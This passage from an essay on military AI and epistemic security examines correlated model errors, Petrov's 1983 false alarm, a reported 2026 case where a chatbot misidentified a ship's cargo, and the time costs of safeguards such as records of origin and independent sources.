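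Buying models from different suppliers protects against shared errors less than it seems to. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two suppliers may also sell the same underlying model under different names.

Organisations can create false agreement even without sharing a model. For example, one agency's AI system might mislabel a ship, and a second agency might copy the label into its database. The first agency's system might later find that entry and treat it as support for the original label.

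A shared system does have the advantage that one repair fixes every copy. Pooled records can also reveal a rare fault, as injury reports did with the glucose sensors, provided someone compares the records with evidence from outside the system.

### Petrov in 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning computer signalled that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to judge whether the attack was real. He correctly reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the satellites' false alarm. Keating (2026) suggests in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that people who ask for a human in the loop on nuclear weapons have someone like Petrov in mind.

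All five reported launches came from the same satellite system, so each report added little evidence to the one before. Petrov doubted them because of what he knew from elsewhere. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he knew that the system was new and had faults. He later said that other operators had also told him they saw no missiles, although the rules gave priority to the computer. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had about a minute to decide and little independent information.

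The Soviet system of people and machines reached the right conclusion that night, but epistemic security requires a system to be reliable, and Petrov gave reasons to doubt that this one was. He told interviewers that he was never certain, and that colleagues with a purely military education might have passed the alarm on, so the system was lucky in who was on shift. His judgement would also have deprived the Soviet leadership of minutes it needed if the attack had been real.

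A more secure arrangement would have required a different type of sensor to confirm an attack. A missile from the United States needed about half an hour to arrive, and ground radar could detect it only after it rose above the horizon. Waiting for radar confirmation would have used up much of the time left to respond.

### The Chinese ship in 2026

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed the episode on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

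*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives the most detailed retelling. A Special Operations Command analyst asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to write up this conclusion in the military's usual intelligence format.

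Commanders prepared to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's sources described armed personnel getting ready to board, and two described military planes in the air, according to Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Officials called off the operation shortly before it began, after they looked more closely at the intelligence and found the mistake.

All of this comes from four unnamed CNN sources. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's questions, and Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately reply to The Straits Times for its article *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. Keating notes that it is also unclear exactly how the analyst used the chatbot and how officials discovered the error. The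 many other articles about the incident retell CNN's, so they do not confirm it, and the four sources may have relied on the same internal account.

If that account is right, the error entered at orientation, when the chatbot misinterpreted real material. Nothing in the published reports suggests that the manifest or the signals intelligence was false, or that anyone tried to deceive the analyst. The second use of AI then helped the mistake spread by putting the chatbot's inference in a familiar format that made it look like conventional intelligence work. Commanders could have refused the operation at any time, but their approval added no separate evidence until someone checked the underlying material.

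Keating calls the incident an apparent textbook case of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, depending on what contrary evidence was available. It fits the commanders less well, because they trusted a colleague's report and apparently didn't know a chatbot was involved. Officials seem to have learned of its part only when they investigated. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers had always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident while seeing less of the sources.

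People stopped the operation by examining the evidence behind the report. They had time to do this because an interception at sea requires preparing aircraft and boarding teams. A missile strike might not have given them that chance. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the armed forces had no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in choosing targets.

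In 2024 the United States and China agreed that AI systems should not have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Such an agreement would not have prevented this incident, because people made all the decisions.

### Minab and the September hearing

On the first day of the same war, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating treats these facts as settled, outdated data as the likely cause, and the role of the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's AI command system, as an open question. Summers writes that Maven, built by Palantir and running Anthropic's model Claude, helped generate and prioritise targets during the war, but that doesn't establish that Maven or Claude selected the school.

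If outdated data was the cause, nobody had to deceive the system, and the software may have processed the old record as its designers intended. Even a careful officer who checked the target against the same database would have found the same entry.

Bloomberg reported, according to Keating, that American forces struck 1,000 targets that day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take 167 hours, enough to occupy seven people for 24 hours. The military may have prepared many of the targets long before, so this estimate doesn't show how much time anyone spent on the school. Palantir has since changed Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. This helps if the second review brings in newer evidence, such as a recent photograph, but rereading the same old record would give the same answer.

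On 16 September, two days before CNN's report, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan commission in the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. The notice for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, including people from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI. Their warning fits what is known about rushed reviewers, but it is expert opinion about a risk and does not establish what happened in Minab.

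Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons then asked for inspectors general to investigate both incidents and look for others the government had not disclosed. Their letter relies on public reports, and IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material they released does not independently establish either failure. An inspector general with access to the chatbot's logs and the target database could provide evidence that doesn't depend on the press.

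### What the safeguards cost in time

Several safeguards could have exposed the false report about the ship earlier. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Safeguard | Extra time | What it could have contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Records of origin | Seconds if software attaches them, minutes by hand | A note that a chatbot had identified the cargo |
| An independent source | Minutes to days | Port records or photographs of the loading |
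| Visible uncertainty | Seconds to read, longer to estimate well | A warning that the cargo was an inference |
| Seeded test errors | A few per cent of reviewers' time | Earlier proof that such reports went unchecked |
| Rebuilding by hand | Often hours | The discovery that the evidence didn't support the conclusion |

*Records of origin* are the easiest safeguard to add. They give each statement's source, its date and whether a person observed it or a machine inferred it. The date matters as much as the source, since it might have led somebody to question an old entry about a building in Minab. The record has to stay attached to the statement through every copy and summary, and it can be lost in a step like the analyst's second use of AI. A record of origin also can't show that a statement is true.

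Independent sources address correlated error directly, but the time needed to consult them varies. A finger prick gives an insulin pump wearer a second reading in about a minute, while a port on another continent may take days to answer a question about cargo. The person checking also has to confirm that the answer doesn't come from the same source as the original claim. If there isn't time for this, an organisation can arrange the second source beforehand, for example by giving a warning centre two types of sensor.

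Uncertainty tends to disappear as information moves up a hierarchy. If a conclusion depends on three separate inferences, each 90% likely to be right, the chance that all three are right is only 73%. Yet the final report may state that a ship *is carrying* nuclear components, even though the doubt could be stated in one line. A percentage can be badly wrong when conditions differ from those in training, so a reader often learns more from a plain description, such as "inferred from two documents, nobody has inspected the cargo". Long chains of inference are one source of what Raska calls the digital fog of war.

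An organisation can use seeded errors to test a whole chain as well as a single reviewer. It could plant a false cargo report in an exercise and record whether the analyst, the editor or the commander catches it. If one report in fifty is planted, the exercise takes about 2% of reviewing time, plus the work of inventing believable mistakes. Somebody could act on a planted report that escapes the exercise, so the organisers need a reliable way to withdraw every copy. Nobody should run such a test on live intelligence in a crisis.

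Rebuilding a conclusion by hand is the most thorough check and the slowest. Someone who hasn't seen the AI's answer works out what the original documents support. Starting from the AI's summary would save time but carry over its errors. If an office produces 50 reports a day and each takes four hours to rebuild, rebuilding a day's reports would take 200 hours. Rebuilding two or three chosen at random would take about ten hours and would gradually show how often the reports are wrong, but it wouldn't protect people who rely on the rest.

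An organisation therefore also has to select some reports by their consequences, and rebuild every report that could lead to the use of force before anyone acts on it. If the report is about a cargo ship that will be at sea for another two days, there is time to spend four hours rebuilding it. A ship's crew with 28 seconds before a missile arrives cannot do this, so they have to test their sensors and classifier before they sail.
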